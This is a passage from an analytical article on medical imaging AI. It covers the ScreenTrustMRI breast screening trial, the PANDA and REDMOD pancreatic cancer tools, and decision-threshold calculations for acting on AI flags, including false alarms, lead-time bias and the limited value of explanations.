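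According to the trial's registration, Karolinska University Hospital's *Using AI to Select Women for Supplemental MRI in Breast Cancer Screening*, the score is multiplied by (110 − age)/70. This leaves a 40-year-old's score unchanged and roughly halves a 74-year-old's, so that younger and older women have similar chances of an MRI. The adjusted score is therefore not a probability of cancer, and two women can have the same score for different reasons. In 16 of the 36 cancers that MRI had found by 2024, the hidden-tumour or future-risk result was higher than the result for signs of cancer. A heatmap of suspicious areas might have been of little use for these women, since those areas were not the main reason for their scores.

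### False alarms, biopsies and uptake

Salim and colleagues' interim paper followed the women from the invitation to the diagnosis:

| Stage | Women |
|---|---|
| Invited to the trial | 3,821 |
| Agreed to join | 1,315 |
| Assigned to MRI | 663 |
| Had the MRI | 559 |
| Recalled because of a finding on MRI | 95 |
| Had a biopsy | 71 |
| Diagnosed with cancer | 36 |

About one in 16 of the women who had an MRI turned out to have cancer. Another 59 were recalled but not diagnosed with cancer. Biopsies were benign in 35 of them, and the other 24 still had no clear answer when the paper came out. For these 24, a finding that nobody could verify had led to an MRI that produced another. In 23 of them, the MRI showed something "probably benign" that doctors could not find on ultrasound. The last woman had a more suspicious lesion that doctors could not locate even when they attempted an MRI-guided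 biopsy. Doctors planned further MRI scans for these women over two years.

Local practice partly explains the number of biopsies. Swedish doctors commonly biopsy "probably benign" findings, and these accounted for 24 of the 35 benign results. A hospital that repeated the scan instead would have done fewer biopsies, but it would have diagnosed seven of the 36 cancers later, because those were also classed as "probably benign".

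Comparing these figures with the final result shows that the MRI group had about 14 fewer failures, with roughly five biopsies for each failure avoided. Half of those biopsies were benign. The tradeoff seems reasonable because a needle biopsy is a small procedure and a late diagnosis can mean much harsher treatment, though women who spend two years waiting for repeat scans may disagree.

Uptake matters more for a screening programme. Only 34% of the invited women joined the trial, and 16% of those assigned to MRI did not have it. The trial's result accounts for the assigned women who did not have MRI, but not for the women who never joined. If a third of flagged women accepted MRI in routine care, and the others had a similar risk, a programme would avoid about seven failures per 1,000 flagged women instead of 21. Uptake might well be higher outside a trial, where women would know they were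 getting the scan. The registered target was 2,500 participants, nearly twice as many as enrolled.

### What the trial counted as a failure

The trial's definition of failure may make MRI look somewhat better than it is. By 2024, three of the cancers found by MRI had already reached the lymph nodes, and about a quarter of the lesions that surgeons removed measured 17 mm or more. If these had counted, the MRI group would have had well over three failures, so the final analysis appears to leave out cancers that the trial's own MRI detected. This is a sensible way to measure delay after a normal mammogram, but it counts a 17 mm tumour found by MRI as a success, even though the same tumour would be a failure if the next mammogram found it.

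MRI also found 36 cancers, many more than the about 14 failures it avoided. Some of the other 22 or so would probably have been small enough at the next mammogram to count as early. Others might have stayed hidden beyond the 27 months, and a few might never have caused harm. Treating a cancer that would never have caused harm is overdiagnosis, which harms the patient even though the flag was correct. Five of the cancers that surgeons removed were purely in situ, meaning they had not invaded the surrounding tissue.

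The women knew which group they were in, which may also have biased the result. Those without MRI could have examined themselves more often or paid for a scan elsewhere, and any cancer, however small, that this revealed between rounds would have counted as a failure. This could explain part of the fivefold difference, but probably not all of it.

Hall reports that interval cancers alone fell by 19.4 per 1,000 women, which accounts for most of the benefit. This is encouraging because interval cancers tend to be aggressive. The equivalent figure in DENSE, an earlier Dutch trial that selected women by breast density, was 4.1. Strand, the Swedish trial's senior author, and colleagues credit the AI selection with finding women at high risk whatever their breast density. The comparison is suggestive, but the trials took place in different countries, with women of different ages.

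Nobody yet knows whether the scans save lives. Gudmundsson reports that the researchers want longer follow-up to measure deaths from breast cancer and have yet to study cost-effectiveness. AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026) gives a reason for caution, describing a study in which MRI detected more early cancers than mammography in high-risk women but did not reduce the rate of advanced cancer.

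Хусаинов (2026), in *Искусственный интеллект подсказал, кому после маммографии нужна МРТ груди*, reports that the trial took place at only one hospital and that two of its authors co-founded a company that develops AI for breast imaging. The tool is not approved for clinical use.

### Why a trial can replace an explanation

Because the trial was randomised, doctors can act on this score without knowing what produced it. Every woman in the trial had a high score, and chance alone decided who was offered MRI. The two groups should therefore have started with about the same number of hidden cancers, so the large difference in failures must be mostly due to the MRI. Some women might have scored high only because the networks responded to something irrelevant, such as a quirk of the mammography machine. Those women gained nothing from the scan, but the trial's result already includes them. A trial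 like this provides the kind of evidence that London's comparison with drugs requires.

The trial did not randomise women with low scores, so it did not directly test whether the score is a good way to choose women for MRI. There is good indirect evidence that it is. Gudmundsson reports just under three failures per 1,000 among women whom the tool classed as low-risk. MRI could therefore have prevented at most three failures per 1,000 of these women, compared with about 21 per 1,000 among women with high scores.

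A trial of this kind justifies only the action it tested, which was one MRI scan within about three months of a normal mammogram. Doctors took biopsies because of something visible on MRI or ultrasound, not because of the score. A surgeon who operated because of the score alone would be wrong about 15 times out of 16 and would not know which part of the breast to operate on.

The result also does not show that yearly MRI would help as much. A first scan picks up tumours that have accumulated over several years, so later scans should find fewer. Lowering the cut-off would add women with less to gain. The networks learned from images from one manufacturer's machines, and the researchers kept the software's settings fixed throughout the trial, so a hospital with other equipment or a newer version would need its own evidence. An explanation might suggest whether a software change is likely to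 matter, but the hospital would still need to measure the effect.

MASAI, a much larger Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the usual reading by two radiologists (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI and no increase in false positives. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not worse than the usual method, so the 12% is weaker evidence of an improvement than it sounds. MASAI supports using AI to help radiologists read mammograms, but it does not show what to do with a woman whose mammogram still looks normal after they have read it, which is the question ScreenTrustMRI addressed.

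### Overlooked lesions in the liver

The study of the liver tool LiON, described in the first section, had no randomised comparison, but LiON found 51 lesions that radiologists had at first overlooked, 15 of them malignant. Xinhua's *Chinese AI diagnostic model detects 15 missed liver cancer cases* (2026) describes the malignant ones as metastases, cancers that had spread from elsewhere in the body. They averaged about 1 cm across, and many were faint or in unusual positions. Radiologists could check them once LiON had marked them, and doctors changed the patients' treatment plans.

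Radiologists had already had a chance to report these lesions, so this is good evidence that the AI helped to find them, but weaker evidence that the patients benefited. Finding a metastasis can spare someone an operation that could no longer cure them, or lead surgeons to remove the metastasis as well as the original tumour. It can also lead to more treatment without a longer life. Measuring how often each happens would require a comparison with similar patients whose doctors did not have the AI.

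The yield was about one overlooked cancer per 690 patients. The other 36 overlooked lesions were not malignant. Radiologists amended 37 reports in total, so at least 22 amendments probably concerned harmless findings. Some of these patients may have had extra scans or an anxious wait, but Xinhua does not report what happened to them.

### PANDA and pancreatic cancer in Ningbo

Pancreatic cancer rarely causes symptoms until it is advanced, and only about 10% of patients survive five years. Doctors can look for it with contrast CT, but its radiation makes it unsuitable for screening everyone. Plain CT uses less radiation and no dye, but tumours are much harder to see on it.

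Wang's *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China* describes a tool for finding tumours on plain scans. To train it, researchers affiliated with the technology company Alibaba asked a radiologist to mark the lesions on contrast scans of more than 2,000 patients, then transferred the marks to plain scans of the same patients. PANDA could therefore learn to recognise tumours that the radiologist might not have been able to see on the plain scans.

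A hospital in Ningbo, in eastern China, began using PANDA in November 2024 on scans that doctors had ordered for other reasons. Zhu Kelei, who heads the pancreatic department, reviews the high-risk scans with colleagues, and they call patients in for more detailed tests if necessary. PANDA issued about 1,400 alerts from more than 180,000 scans. The doctors decided that about 300 needed follow-up and found about two dozen cancers, 14 of them early.

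That is about one cancer for every 58 alerts, and one for every 12 or 13 alerts that the doctors thought needed follow-up. The specialists' review removed nearly four in five alerts before the patients had any further tests, and the remaining alerts were about five times as likely as alerts overall to lead to a cancer diagnosis.

The doctors who reviewed the alerts may also have dismissed some real cancers. If 1% of the roughly 1,100 alerts they dismissed were correct, they missed about 11 cancers, nearly half as many as they found. Zhu said the hospital did not have enough staff to contact everyone who needed follow-up, so some of the patients it did not reach may have cancer. PANDA will also have failed to flag some cancers.

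PANDA raised more alerts in Ningbo than earlier research might suggest. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a review, cites a specificity of 99.9% from past scans of 20,530 patients. At that rate, PANDA would have raised about 180 false alarms in Ningbo, but nearly 1,400 of its alerts did not lead to a cancer diagnosis. Part of the gap may come from what counts as a false alarm, since PANDA sometimes flags pancreatitis, an inflammation that needs attention but is not cancer.

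A later count is much higher, but it is hard to reconcile with the first. *AI医生的“全科时代”来了* (夏, 2026), a Hangzhou newspaper report, gives totals for the same hospital up to early August 2026. By then PANDA had analysed more than 240,000 scans and found 84 pancreatic cancers, 43 of them early, and 38 patients had had surgery intended to cure them. If the two counts are comparable, the last 60,000 scans produced about 60 cancers, or one per 1,000, compared with one per 7,500 before. More likely, the newer total includes cancers that the earlier one left out, such as those doctors already suspected.

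### What is missing without a comparison group

PANDA may have saved some patients' lives, but nobody can tell which ones from these records. Zhu went further, telling Wang, "I think you can 100% say AI saved their lives". The 20 patients with the most common and deadliest type of pancreatic cancer had all come to the hospital with complaints such as bloating or nausea, so doctors might have found some of these cancers soon afterwards without PANDA. A real gain is more likely for the several patients whose scans had raised no alarm until PANDA flagged them. Another patient, a retired bricklayer named Qiu Sijun, had no symptoms and had gone for a routine diabetes check-up. His tumour was a less aggressive type, and surgery might still have cured him if doctors had found it later.

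The best sign of a benefit is the share of cancers found at an early stage, which was a little over half in Ningbo. 夏 reports that more than 80% of pancreatic cancers are normally advanced at diagnosis. However, slow-growing tumours stay small for longer, so screening tends to find more of them than fast-growing ones. Patients found by screening will therefore do better on average than other patients, even if earlier treatment makes no difference.

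Earlier diagnosis can also raise survival figures without helping anyone live longer. 夏 mentions a trial in Shanghai in which one-year survival was 90% in the screened group and 49% in the control group. Suppose a patient will die in December 2028 whatever doctors do. If symptoms lead to a diagnosis in June 2028, the patient survives for six months. If AI leads to a diagnosis in June 2027, the patient survives for 18 months and counts as a one-year survivor, despite dying on the same date. Random assignment does not remove this bias if researchers measure survival from the date of diagnosis. They need to compare deaths among everyone assigned to each group, including people who never had cancer.

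*Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer* found no study showing that imaging AI for this disease leads to earlier diagnosis, more operations or longer survival. A trial led from Zhejiang may provide better evidence. According to the trial register MedPath, it will randomly assign radiologists to read plain CT scans with or without a newer version of PANDA, then compare the stage of the cancers, how many tumors surgeons could remove, and long-term survival.

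TrialX, another register, lists what appears to be the same project, with scans from November 2025 to August 2027. Patients will be recalled for further examination if the AI flags cancer but their radiology report mentions no lesion. These recalls should show how often the AI is right when radiologists have reported nothing. But if they include patients whose radiologists worked without AI, both groups will benefit from the AI, and the trial will underestimate its effect on survival.

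### REDMOD and pancreases that look normal

PANDA mostly flags lesions, including ones that are hard to see. REDMOD, a model described in the journal Gut in April 2026, looks for pancreatic cancer in scans on which the pancreas appears normal. Researchers tested it on CT scans that had been taken a median of 475 days before the patients were diagnosed with pancreatic cancer. It flagged 73% of these scans, while radiologists identified 39%. Its specificity was about 88%.

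REDMOD relies on texture, which it measures partly with wavelets. A wavelet filter separates an image into broad areas of brightness and finer detail. The simplest version takes pixels in pairs and calculates each pair's average and half the difference between the two values. If four neighbouring pixels all have a value of 42, both averages are 42 and both half-differences are zero. Pixels with values of 40, 44, 40 and 44 have the same averages, but their half-differences are both −2. Repeating the calculation on the averages picks up coarser patterns. The software then summarises the results for the whole pancreas, for instance by measuring how much the half-differences vary.

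A radiologist would not notice such a small change because CT scans are naturally grainy. The software can detect it by combining thousands of pixels. Each feature has a name and an exact formula, so REDMOD is less mysterious than a deep network that works directly on the image. But a doctor who learns that a patient's fine horizontal detail is unusually variable still has nothing to look for on the scan. The feature may also change with the scanner or its settings, and the doctor could not see that either.

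The 475 days are the time between the scans and diagnosis, and doctors might not have been able to treat the cancer that much earlier. The study was retrospective, so nobody acted on REDMOD's flags. If a flagged patient had returned for an MRI or an endoscopic ultrasound (which uses a small probe passed down the throat), the tumour might still have been too small to find. Doctors would then have had to decide how often to repeat the tests and when to stop.

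REDMOD would also raise many more false alarms than PANDA. At a specificity of 88%, it would wrongly flag about 21,600 people if a hospital ran it on 180,000 scans like those in Ningbo. It could be practical only for people already at raised risk, and even if 1% of them had a hidden cancer, about one flag in 17 would be correct. AI-PACED, the trial meant to take this work into practice, will be most useful if it reports what happens to flagged patients whose further tests show nothing.

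### Harm from false flags and dismissed ones

Ajit Goenka, a radiologist at the Mayo Clinic who studies early diagnosis of pancreatic cancer, told Wang that hundreds of people in Ningbo might have faced the terror of a possible cancer diagnosis and had expensive, invasive tests before learning that they were healthy. That is probably close to the upper limit, since the hospital's figures show that about 276 of the alerts doctors wanted to follow up did not lead to a cancer diagnosis, and the staff did not reach everyone. Wang does not report how many patients had an invasive test, the number that would matter most for judging the harm.

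ScreenTrustMRI gives a firmer count of the harm from false flags, with 35 benign biopsies and 24 unresolved findings among 559 women. It also gives the best estimate of the harm from not acting on flags. The women assigned to routine screening had high scores that their doctors did not follow up with MRI, and about 17 of them had an early detection failure. Nobody knew at the time whether MRI would help, so their doctors had not made a mistake. Most of the other 635 or so women, who had no such failure, would have gained little more than reassurance from a scan.

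Patients can also dismiss a flag. Zhu said some people in Ningbo may refuse to return because they suspect the hospital of trying to make money. A clear account of how often the alerts are right might persuade some of them, though probably not those who also distrust the hospital's figures.

Harm from a dismissed flag is easy to miss in ordinary hospital records. An unnecessary biopsy is recorded along with its result, but if a doctor dismisses an alert and the patient is diagnosed with cancer a year later, perhaps at another hospital, nobody may connect the two. Hospitals could find these cases by storing every alert with the doctor's decision and the reason for it, then checking the patients against a cancer registry after a year or two. Doing this for the 1,100 dismissed alerts in Ningbo would show how safely specialists can overrule PANDA, and no patient would need another scan.

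## Decision analysis: treat, test further or wait

Following up flagged patients shows how often an alert leads to a cancer diagnosis. Decision analysis is needed to work out how likely cancer must be before a doctor should act, by weighing the harm of treating healthy people against the benefit of treating sick ones. For a flag on a pancreas that looks normal, the calculation rules out immediate surgery. It narrowly supports a confirmatory test, but that depends on an accuracy figure that may be wrong.

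### The treatment threshold

In 1975, the physicians Pauker and Kassirer asked how likely a disease must be to justify treatment when no further test is available. Their answer uses two quantities. The benefit, B, is how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without it. The harm, H, is how much worse off a healthy patient is with treatment than without it. If the probability of disease is p, treatment brings an average gain of p × B and an average loss of (1 − p) × H. These are equal when:

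p × B = (1 − p) × H

Solving for p gives the treatment threshold:

p = H ÷ (H + B)

Above this probability, treatment should do more good than harm. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the same formula as 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), which shows that the threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm. If treatment helps a sick patient nine times as much as it harms a healthy one, the threshold is 10%.

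The threshold can be very low when treatment is safe. Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013), in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, estimated that untreated malaria kills about 3.7% of the young children in Burkina Faso who have it, while the drugs kill at most about one patient in 10,000. If only deaths are counted, a nurse should treat a feverish child when the chance of malaria is above 0.3%.

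Pancreatic surgery is much more dangerous. *Outcomes following Pancreatoduodenectomy in Patients ≥80 Years* (Scherber, Holländer and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,305 German operations to remove the head of the pancreas. Among patients under 80, 4.4% died in hospital and 28.3% had severe complications. If a severe complication is a quarter as bad as a death, H is about 11.5 points, on a scale where one death is 100 points.

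B, the net benefit of treating a patient who has cancer, is harder to estimate. Suppose removing an early cancer raises a patient's chance of being alive in five years from 10% to 47%, a gain of 37 points. Complications reduce that gain by about 7 points, so B is 30. The treatment threshold is then 11.5 ÷ (11.5 + 30), or 28%. The 47% and the weight given to complications are both assumptions, and changing either can change the decision.

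### From a flag to a probability

REDMOD, the tool that looks for pancreatic cancer on normal-looking CT scans, flagged 73% of the scans from patients who later developed the disease. The specificity of about 88% given earlier came from a public collection of just 80 patients. BMJ Group's *Offers potential to shift diagnosis to early stage, treatable disease, say researchers* reports a specificity of just over 81% in 539 patients from several hospitals. The table uses the more favourable 88%. It assumes that 1% of 10,000 people have a hidden cancer and that everyone flagged has a confirmatory test with 90% sensitivity and specificity.

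| Group | Cancer | No cancer | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Flagged | 73 | 1,188 | 5.8% |
| Flagged, then positive on the confirmatory test | 66 | 119 | 36% |
| Flagged, then negative on the confirmatory test | 7 | 1,069 | 0.7% |

A flagged patient's 5.8% chance of having cancer is far below the 28% threshold for surgery. Operating on all 1,261 flagged patients would expose 1,188 people without cancer to the risks of major surgery. The surgeon would also not know which part of the pancreas to remove, and removing the whole organ would leave the patient dependent on insulin.

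Flags were correct much more often in the study that tested REDMOD, because 63 of its 493 test patients had cancer (HealthDay, 2026). With the sensitivity and specificity in the table, 47% of flags in such a group would be correct. Ajit Goenka, the study's senior author, said in GI & Hepatology News' *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT more than a year before* that nobody has yet tested the tool at the prevalence expected in practice.

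### When another test is worthwhile

Pauker and Kassirer added a diagnostic test to their model in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The doctor can now leave the patient alone, treat immediately, or test and treat only if the result is positive. This splits the treatment threshold in two. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give formulas that include the harm of the test itself. If Se is the test's sensitivity, Sp its specificity and T its harm:

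testing threshold = [(1 − Sp) × H + T] ÷ [(1 − Sp) × H + Se × B]

test-treatment threshold = [Sp × H − T] ÷ [Sp × H + (1 − Se) × B]

At the testing threshold, the benefit of treating the sick patients the test finds equals the harm of the test plus the harm of treating healthy people who test positive. At the test-treatment threshold, the harm avoided by preventing unnecessary treatment equals the harm of the test plus the harm of not treating the sick patients it misses.

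For a harmless test with 90% sensitivity and specificity, the thresholds are about 4% and 77%. Below 4%, even a positive result would leave the chance of cancer under 28%, the point at which surgery becomes worthwhile, and above 77%, even a negative result would leave it over 28%. The result can change what the doctor should do only between the two thresholds. A text from National Academies Press gives the example of a patient whose chance of disease would be 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. There is no point in testing this patient if the doctor would treat at either probability.

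The next table compares the steps open to a doctor. It treats MRI as the harmless 90% test. For needle biopsy guided by endoscopic ultrasound, *Efficacy of Endoscopic Ultrasound‐guided Fine Needle Biopsy With Simplified Macroscopic On‐site Evaluation* reports complications in 1.1% of 1,232 procedures, and *Risk factors associated with adverse events during endoscopic ultrasound-guided tissue sampling* in 2.5% of 4,097. Neither recorded a death. The calculation uses the higher rate and again counts a complication as a quarter of a death. It also uses the lowest accuracy figures cited in *Safety and Diagnostic Yield of Endoscopic Ultrasound-Guided Fine-Needle Biopsy*, a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 96.5%.

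| Next step | Worthwhile if the chance of cancer is |
|---|---|
| MRI | 4% to 77% |
| Needle biopsy of a visible lesion | 4% to 67% |
| Surgery, if no further test is possible | Above 28% |
| Surgery without a biopsy, if a biopsy is possible | Above 67% |

A flagged patient with a 5.8% chance of cancer, similar to that of the women who had MRI in ScreenTrustMRI, should therefore have the MRI. That chance is also high enough to justify a biopsy, but a doctor cannot biopsy a lesion that nobody can see. If the MRI shows a lesion, the chance rises to 36%. That would justify surgery if no other test existed, but the doctor can now take a biopsy first. A positive biopsy would raise the chance to about 93%, and a negative one would lower it to about 8%, which is still too high to send the patient home without follow-up.

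MRI may be much worse than the 90% test in the example. *Long-term yield of pancreatic cancer surveillance in high-risk individuals* (Overbeek, Levink and colleagues, 2021) followed 366 Dutch people with a high inherited risk, who had both MRI and endoscopic ultrasound every year. Ultrasound showed all the solid lesions that any scan found, while MRI showed 22%. If MRI found 22% of the cancers REDMOD flags, a positive result would raise the chance of cancer from 5.8% to only 12%, and a negative one would lower it to 5.1%. Either result would leave the diagnosis uncertain, so the patient would need endoscopic ultrasound, which involves sedation and could also miss a tumour too small for any scan to show.

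The example also assumes that REDMOD's errors and the confirmatory test's errors are independent. Böttcher and Felder make the same assumption for combined tests but acknowledge that real results may be correlated. For instance, an inflamed pancreas might cause a false positive on both. If the confirmatory test were positive for 20% of the false flags instead of 10%, a positive result would mean a 22% chance of cancer, too low for surgery.

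### How delay changes the thresholds

The analysis so far assumes that B is fixed, but B shrinks as a tumour grows. By the time surgeons usually operate on pancreatic cancer, much of the possible benefit has gone. *Real-world outcomes following adjuvant chemotherapy for resected pancreatic cancer* describes 411 patients who had a tumour removed. Half had died by 21 months, and only 14% were alive after five years.

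Waiting can be added to the model by using a smaller benefit, B′, for surgery that comes after the test. Immediate surgery keeps the full B. For a harmless test, the thresholds become:

testing threshold = (1 − Sp) × H ÷ [(1 − Sp) × H + Se × B′]

test-treatment threshold = Sp × H ÷ [Sp × H + B − Se × B′]

The table shows the result for the 90% test.

| Benefit lost while waiting | Test if the chance of cancer is |
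|---|---|
| None | 4.1% to 77% |
| 3 points | 4.5% to 64% |
| 10 points | 6.0% to 46% |
| 20 points | 11% to 33% |

Delay narrows the range from both ends. The upper limit falls because waiting for a result does more harm to patients with cancer, and the lower limit rises because a late result can help them less. A flagged patient at 5.8% should have a prompt scan, but would fall just short of the threshold if the wait did 10 points of harm. A patient at 36% should be tested again before surgery if waiting does 10 points of harm, but should have surgery at once if it does 20.

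Nobody knows which row describes cancers that AI finds on normal-looking scans. Of the 219 patients in REDMOD's study who later developed cancer, a quarter had their scan more than two years before diagnosis, so waiting a few months might do some patients little harm. But for 40%, the scan came only three to 12 months before diagnosis.

The Dutch surveillance programme shows what can go wrong while doctors wait. When its expert panel was worried about a lesion but not ready to recommend surgery, it repeated the scans after three or six months. One woman had these repeat scans for two years because of a possible solid area in a cyst. Two needle samples showed no cancer and the lesion did not progress, so she went back to yearly scans. A month later she developed pain, and CT showed a new 2 cm lesion. She died four months after the diagnosis. Three other people in the programme also developed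 symptoms of advanced cancer between visits.

A repeat scan is most useful for showing change, such as a lesion that has grown. Running REDMOD on the repeat scan would add less, because any unusual anatomy that caused a false flag the first time would still be there months later. A second flag is therefore much weaker confirmation than a positive result from a different kind of test. BMJ Group reports that REDMOD gave the same result on 90% to 92% of repeat scans and presents this as a sign that it detects real disease, but unchanged anatomy could also produce consistent results.

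### Overdiagnosis and lead time

Early action can look better than it is because survival figures exaggerate B. *Hereditary Pancreatic Cancer* cites a study in which patients whose cancer was found through surveillance survived a median of 9.8 years, compared with 1.5 years for other patients. Some of that difference is due to lead-time bias, described earlier, which makes survival look longer when the diagnosis comes sooner.

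Even a lead time of 475 days, the median in REDMOD's study, is too short to explain a gap of more than eight years. The people in surveillance may also have been healthier or had slower-growing tumours, and earlier surgery probably saved some of them. But the same review cites five-year survival of 73% in one programme and 32% in another, and Overbeek and colleagues found a median survival of only 18 months and could not demonstrate a benefit. If 10 of the 30 points assumed for B are due to lead time, the treatment threshold rises from 28% to 36%, and the expected benefit and harm of surgery after a positive confirmatory test would be about equal.

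The REDMOD researchers, quoted by BMJ Group, estimate from modelling that survival would more than double if the share of pancreatic cancers still localised at diagnosis rose from 10% to 50%. REDMOD could achieve this only if doctors could find and remove the cancers it flags while they were still localised.

Overdiagnosis also reduces B, because surgery harms overdiagnosed patients without benefiting them. If a fifth of the cancers were overdiagnosed, the average benefit would fall from 30 points to about 22 and the threshold would rise to 35%. Pancreatic cancer is so deadly that the true share may well be smaller, except among people likely to die of something else first.

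Abnormalities that might never become cancer are a bigger worry. Of the 17 people in the Dutch programme who had surgery, six had pancreatic cancer, seven had low-grade changes that can precede it, two had small tumours of another type, one had an inflammatory disease and one had nothing abnormal. Counting the low-grade changes as successes would raise the share of justified operations from 35% to 76%, although many of those changes might never have progressed. *Patient-reported burden of intensified surveillance and surgery in high-risk individuals* reports that in large programmes up to half of surgical patients had only low-grade changes or none.

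The 35% is close to the 36% in the worked example, which suggests that experienced teams already operate at about this probability, but those teams were removing lesions they could see.

### What an explanation is worth

An explanation can go into the model as if it were another test. Suppose that a doctor finds the explanation convincing for some share of the true flags and some share of the false ones. Then:

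odds of cancer after a convincing explanation = odds before × (share of true flags with a convincing explanation ÷ share of false flags with one)

For REDMOD, the odds before the explanation are 73 to 1,188. The table shows three imaginary explanations.

| Convincing for true flags | Convincing for false flags | Chance of cancer if convincing | Chance of cancer if unconvincing |
|---|---|---|---|
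| 80% | 80% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 60% | 40% | 8.4% | 3.9% |
| 80% | 12% | 29% | 1.4% |

In the top row, the doctor may feel much surer after reading the explanation, but the chance of cancer has not changed. To justify surgery when no other test is possible, an explanation would have to be convincing about six times as often for true flags as for false ones. If a biopsy is possible, the ratio would have to be about 33 to justify surgery without one.

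Heatmaps have fallen far short of this. In the experiment by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists followed the AI's correct outputs about 1.7 times as often as its wrong ones, with or without heatmaps. Those outputs included negative results as well as flags, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that heatmaps helped the radiologists judge which outputs to trust.

A weaker explanation could still affect whether a patient has the MRI. With the explanation in the middle row, the chance of cancer after an unconvincing explanation is 3.9%, just below the testing threshold. Not scanning those patients would avoid 742 MRIs but miss 29 of the 73 cancers that REDMOD found. Because 3.9% is so close to the threshold, the benefits and harms nearly cancel out. The net gain would be equivalent to preventing about a third of one death, and few patients or doctors would accept 29 missed cancers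 for that.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a more general limit. Their argument has three steps:

1. Software calculates an explanation from the model's input and its output.
2. An ideal reasoner who already has both, and knows how they relate to disease, could work out everything the explanation reveals about the patient.
3. The explanation therefore cannot improve that reasoner's decisions.

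Real doctors are not ideal reasoners. A radiologist has the same CT scan as REDMOD but cannot see its fine texture, so an explanation could draw attention to information the radiologist has missed. It could also prompt the doctor to use information the software lacks, such as the patient's history. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise measures the value of AI assistance by the combined information of the AI and the person, not by the AI's accuracy alone.

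Whether explanations help people in practice has to be measured. Guo and colleagues cite an analysis of 370 studies in which explanations did not significantly improve decisions. They also re-examined an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting words at random raised it by 7. Most of the benefit may therefore have had little to do with the model's reasons, perhaps because any highlighting made people read more carefully.

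### Uncertain inputs and patients' values

The 28% threshold is approximate because it depends on the death rate after surgery. *The Progress of Pancreatectomy for Pancreatic Cancer Treatment* reports death rates after pancreatic surgery of 1.3% in the United States and 4.7% in Germany. Among German patients aged 80 or over, 8.2% died in hospital. The threshold is 22% with the American rate and 34% with the rate for the oldest German patients. A 36% chance of cancer is above both, so this uncertainty alone would not change the decision for a patient at that risk.

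Patients' values make more difference. The threshold is 11% for a patient who cares only about being alive in five years, and 45% for one who thinks a severe complication is half as bad as death. If both had identical scans and a 36% chance of cancer, the first should choose surgery and the second should not. Djulbegovic and colleagues account for this with a weight for how much the patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease.

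Doctors' own thresholds can be much higher than calculated ones. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) found that calculations support treating tuberculosis at a probability of 2% to 3%, but most doctors said they would wait until it reached 20% to 50%. One reason may be that doctors feel worse about harm they cause than about harm they fail to prevent. In a Rwandan study, including regret and cost raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2015) adds regret to the formula, and the result describes doctors' behaviour better. But a doctor's regret is a poor reason to withhold treatment that the patient would want.

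The definition of "disease" poses a subtler problem. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the formula counts the same outcome twice if the disease is defined by the event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a recurrent blood clot. A similar problem could arise with REDMOD, because its researchers counted a flag as correct if the patient was later diagnosed with cancer. The 5.8% is therefore the chance of a future diagnosis, and some patients who will be diagnosed may not yet have a tumour that a surgeon could remove. Using 30 points as the benefit for all of them would exaggerate the value of acting now.

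### Accuracy at a new hospital

REDMOD's specificity matters more than any of the surgical figures. GI & Hepatology News reports that it was 81.1% in the main test set. At that rate, the tool would raise about 1,871 false flags among the 10,000 people instead of 1,188, and the chance that a flagged person has cancer would fall from 5.8% to 3.8%, below the 4.1% testing threshold. Even after a positive confirmatory test, the chance would be 26%, too low for surgery. With only 80 patients, the gap between 81.1% and 87.5% could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that the tool works better in some hospitals.

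Prevalence could also change the decision. At 88% specificity, only 3% of flags would be correct if 0.5% of the people scanned had a hidden cancer, compared with 11% if 2% had one. This is why Goenka wants to use REDMOD in groups at raised risk, such as people with newly diagnosed diabetes and other warning signs. *Artificial intelligence detection of pancreatic cancer* notes that the US Preventive Services Task Force advises against pancreatic cancer screening for adults without such risk factors.

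Early results tend to be too optimistic. *Potential of artificial intelligence in the risk stratification for and early detection* describes an earlier texture-based model for the same task. That model had an area under the curve of 0.98 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing) in a study where more than a third of the patients later developed cancer. REDMOD scored 0.82 in its larger and more realistic test.

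A hospital could check the software's specificity before acting on its flags by running it on old scans from people who still had no pancreatic cancer three years later. About 500 scans would measure specificity to within three or four percentage points, enough to distinguish 81% from 88%. Sensitivity is harder to check because few hospitals have many scans taken before a pancreatic cancer became visible. REDMOD's test set had only 63 such patients, so the software's true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 82%.

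## Studies of multidisciplinary teams

The decision analysis assumed that one doctor acts on one probability. In practice, specialists from several fields usually meet before brain surgery or major cancer treatment, and each knows something different about the patient. When a neuroradiologist cannot see a lesion that software has marked, colleagues may still have evidence for or against it. No published study seems to have observed a team deciding what to do about such a mark. The closest evidence comes from epilepsy teams that used automated EEG analysis. Studies of cancer and rheumatology teams mostly measure how often a language model agrees with the team, which does not show that either is right.

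### Separate evidence from other specialists

A cancer team can consider a doubtful scan alongside blood tests, other scans and the patient's fitness for treatment. According to *Seminars in epileptology*, US guidelines recommend that a neurosurgeon, a neuropsychologist, epilepsy specialists and a neuroradiologist attend every epilepsy surgery meeting. Together they judge whether surgery is suitable, which procedure is best, and how likely it is to succeed or cause harm. The epilepsy specialists know how the patient's seizures begin and what the EEG recorded, neither of which MELD Graph takes into account.

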